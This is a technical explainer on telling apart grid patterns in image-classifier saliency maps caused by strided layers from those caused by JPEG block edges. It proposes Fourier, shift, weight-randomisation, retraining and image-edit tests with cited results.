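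Strides can add peaks at 14 and 7 cycles, for periods of 16 and 32 pixels. JPEG software often stores colour at half resolution, so colour blocks can be 16 pixels wide, but JPEG has no 32-pixel blocks. A peak at 7 cycles therefore points to the strides, although block edges could still contribute to the peak at 28 cycles. With a vision transformer, the auditor should check whether the peak at 28 is only a harmonic of one at 14, which 16-pixel patches would produce.

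The position of the lines is also a clue. Forensic software locates JPEG grids in photographs. One method reviewed in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) tries several grid positions and looks for places where the grid no longer fits. If the lines in the map match the block edges, that is only weak evidence that JPEG compression caused them, because strides also produce lines at fixed positions.

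### Randomise the weights

Next, the auditor computes maps for the same architecture with several sets of random weights. If the peak at 28 cycles is still there, the architecture can produce it without training data, as one would expect from the spectra of untrained networks.

An untrained convolution can act as an edge detector, as Adebayo and colleagues showed, so an untrained network's saliency map might show the block edges of a JPEG photograph. Uncompressed photographs avoid this problem. For these, the explanation based on strides predicts a grid, while the two based on learned block edges predict none.

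A stronger peak after training doesn't prove that the data contained a grid. Kinoshita and Kiya point out that the checkerboard in the backward pass also affects the filters a network learns, so training could strengthen the grid a stride produces even on clean images.

### Shift the picture by one pixel

If the auditor moves the photograph one pixel to the right, a grid caused by the strides should stay at the same columns of the map, while a grid caused by the photograph's block edges should move one column to the right.

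The reason is that a strided layer keeps only some positions. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of max pooling with a window and stride of 2, which turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one pixel, with the last value moving to the front, the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. After a shift of two, it is 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the original output moved by one place. Pooling is equivalent to computing the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. After a shift of two, the layer keeps the same results in new places, but after a shift of one, it keeps the results it previously discarded.

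Signal-processing engineers call this aliasing, which happens when too few samples make fine detail look like a coarser pattern. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, Zhang found that each pooling layer doubled the shift needed for the features to move exactly with the image. With five stride-2 layers, that shift is 32 pixels. Only one in 1,024 (32²) shifts is then a multiple of the total stride in both directions, by the reasoning in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018). *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy also varies periodically, recovering when the shift is a multiple of the pooling stride.

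Let $T$ be a shift of 32 pixels. If $S(Tx) = S(x)$ for every image, ignoring the borders, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla S(Tx) = T\,\nabla S(x).$$

If the auditor shifts the photograph by 32 pixels, the whole map moves with it, including any grid from the strides. An 8-pixel grid moved by 32 pixels lands on itself, so the auditor can't use this shift to find the grid's cause. Shifts of 8 and 16 pixels are useless for the same reason.

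A shift of 4 moves the lines furthest from where they were. Let $F(\delta)$ be the Fourier component at 28 cycles after a shift of $\delta$ pixels, $A$ the part fixed to the network's pixel lattice, and $B$ the part that follows the photograph. Then

$$F(\delta) = A + B\,e^{-i\pi\delta/4}.$$

At $\delta = 4$, the last factor is −1. If the component is 5 before the shift and 1 after it, then $A + B = 5$ and $A - B = 1$, so the fixed part is 3 and the moving part is 2.

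This calculation assumes that shifting changes neither part's strength, which is only roughly true. Azulay and Weiss found that moving a crop by one pixel changed the predicted class of about 6% of images for a ResNet50 in PyTorch, and that the rate could approach 30% with other ways of shifting. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found the same problem in a newer network, the vision transformer DINOv2, which changed its predicted class for 2.4% of images after a random one-pixel shift. The auditor should therefore average over many images and leave out those whose predicted class changes.

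Shifting the image by moving its last column to the front creates an artificial seam, so it is better to start the 224-pixel crop at pixel 15 or 12 of the larger photograph instead of pixel 16. Saving the shifted crop as a new JPEG file would ruin the test by adding a second set of blocks aligned with the crop.

A grid that stays in place when the block edges move can still come from the data, because a network that learned to detect edges at columns 8, 16 and 24 may remain sensitive there. Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* that networks can learn such positions. They trained four networks to identify which of 28 camera models took a picture. When the training images were all aligned with the JPEG grid and the test images were random crops, no network exceeded an accuracy of 0.71. In every other combination, all four exceeded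 0.88. Networks trained to recognise objects showed no systematic change. A learned dependence on fixed block positions is therefore more plausible in a camera detector than in an ordinary object classifier.

Changing the strided layers tests the architecture more directly. Zhang blurs each feature map before the network discards positions, with weights such as (1, 2, 1) or (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). Both kernels meet Kinoshita and Kiya's condition for a stride of 2, so a constant gradient passes back through the blur without a grid. If the strides cause the 8-pixel grid, it should fade in a network trained with these filters. Blurring raised the accuracy of Zhang's ResNet50 by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, so the network used for the test need not be less accurate. To save computation, he left its first strided layer unchanged, so a 2-pixel grid could remain.

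Similar changes exist for transformers. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a small transformer kept its prediction after 83.7% of random whole-pixel shifts. A redesigned version with almost the same accuracy kept its prediction after 99.2%. For an existing convolutional network, the auditor could use the replacement layers that Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) trained in *Smooth Deep Saliency*.

### Retrain on clean data

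If JPEG block edges in the training images caused the grid, the grid should weaken in networks trained on images without those edges. The auditor needs photographs that have never been compressed, because converting JPEG files to a lossless format leaves the edges in the pixels. The networks must also start from random weights, because the usual pretrained weights come from training on ImageNet, where most photographs are JPEG files of quality 96, as Grommelt and colleagues note.

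Uncompressed photographs also contain more fine detail, which could change the maps for other reasons. As a control, the auditor can train on compressed photographs cropped at random positions, which keeps the damage from compression but spreads the block edges over all eight possible offsets. This tests only whether the pattern depends on the edges being in fixed places.

One new network is not enough, because retraining alone changes a map. If the auditor trained five networks on each version of the data and the data made no difference, all five clean networks would have lower peaks than all five others only once in 252 times. With three of each, this would happen once in 20 times. The runs should differ in more than their starting weights, since *Agree to Disagree* (2021) measured the effects of the seed, the order of the data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training)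 separately.

Some explanations vary less between networks than the input gradient does. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), LIME maps from ten networks of the same design had an average correlation of about 0.85, and Grad-CAM maps also agreed closely. This agreement does not justify using fewer networks for gradient maps.

A weaker grid after training on clean data shows that the data affected the gradient, but not that the original network's predictions depend on block edges.

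### Add, remove or move the pattern

The gradient measures how the network's output responds to tiny changes in single pixels, while a block edge is a larger change to many pixels at once. To find out whether the network relies on the edges, the auditor has to change them and check whether the predictions change.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this with surgical ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They tested a melanoma classifier on 130 skin lesions, 107 of them benign. The classifier was correct on 90 of the benign lesions (84.1%) when the pictures had no skin markings, and on 49 (45.8%) when they did.

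In the JPEG case, the auditor can make three versions of each uncompressed photograph without moving anything in it:

- the original
- a version compressed with its block edges where the training images had them
- a version compressed with the edges four pixels away

For the last version, the auditor compresses a slightly larger area that starts four pixels further up and to the left, then cuts out the same 224 by 224 pixels. The two compressed versions have lost about the same amount of detail, so if their predictions differ, the position of the edges is the likely cause. If the training classes differed in compression, the auditor can also calculate the spurious score, the share of other images that switch to the compressed class.

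A difference between the original and both compressed versions is harder to interpret, because compression removes detail as well as adding edges. A useful control would be the average of the compressed pictures for all 64 possible block positions, which would still lack much of the detail but have no regular edges.

*AEROBLADE* (2024) made a clean comparison of this kind with a detector of generated images. The detector works on difference images, which show how a picture differs from its reconstruction by a generator. All 1,000 difference images came from generated pictures, but half were labelled "real", and the detector's accuracy was about 50%, as expected. When that half was converted to JPEG, the detector classified it as real. Nothing else had changed, so the file format caused the new classification.

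Cruder edits can mislead. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in photographs and found that a ResNet-50 responded to the mask itself, drifting towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to what remained. An auditor who painted over the block edges could likewise create a new grid and mistake the network's response to it for reliance on the old one. Training networks on masked images reduced the problem, but the result then describes the new networks rather than the original.

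It helps to compare the effect of an edit with that of the real feature it imitates. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) pasted rulers onto skin photographs, relying on an earlier finding that the effect of pasted rulers did not differ significantly from that of real ones.

Even realistic edits should be tested on control networks. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to vary features such as pigmentation. Classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels also responded significantly to these edits, although they had learned nothing about melanoma. The real classifiers' response to pigmentation was about four times as large after correction for the scale of each network's outputs. In raw logits, one shuffled-label network seemed to respond only 2% as strongly as a typical melanoma classifier,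 but after correction the figure was 47%. The pigmentation edit also changed a different feature, a bluish-white veil, more than it changed pigmentation.

For the JPEG case, the networks retrained on clean data can serve as controls. If moving the block edges changes 5% of the audited network's predictions and 5% of the controls' predictions, the test provides no evidence that the audited network relies on the edges' position.

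### Predicted results for the 8-pixel grid

| Test | Strides alone | Uses block edges anywhere | Uses block edges at fixed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | Grid present | Grid present | Grid present |
| Fourier transform | Peak at 28 cycles, perhaps also at 7 and 14 | Peak at 28 and its multiples | Peak at 28 and its multiples |
| Random weights, uncompressed photographs | Grid present | No grid | No grid |
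| Photograph shifted by 1 or 4 pixels | Grid stays | Grid moves | Grid may stay |
| Retraining on clean data | Grid remains | Grid weakens | Grid weakens |
| Block edges added or moved | Predictions change no more than in controls | Predictions change when edges appear | Predictions also change when edges move |

Randomising the weights and editing the images have the most published support. Researchers have also applied Fourier transforms to gradient maps and compared networks trained with different seeds or data. However, matching a map's peaks to JPEG blocks and retraining to explain a grid are proposals based on reasoning. Checking the raw values is also such a proposal, although the resizing faults that motivate it are well documented.

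The shift test is also a proposal. Published shift experiments mostly measure predictions and feature maps. The closest published test is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023), which compares the map of a transformed image with the transformed map of the original. In selected failures on Fashion-MNIST, the two maps had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.21, where 1 means identical, although the predictions barely changed. Unstable speckle could lower this score as much as a fixed grid could, so the auditor should track the peak at 28 cycles instead.

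Several causes may act together. Suppose random networks show the grid, retraining on clean images halves it, and moving the block edges affects the audited network no more than the controls. The strides would then be enough to produce a grid, and training on JPEG images would have strengthened it, but there would be no evidence that the predictions depend on where the block edges lie.
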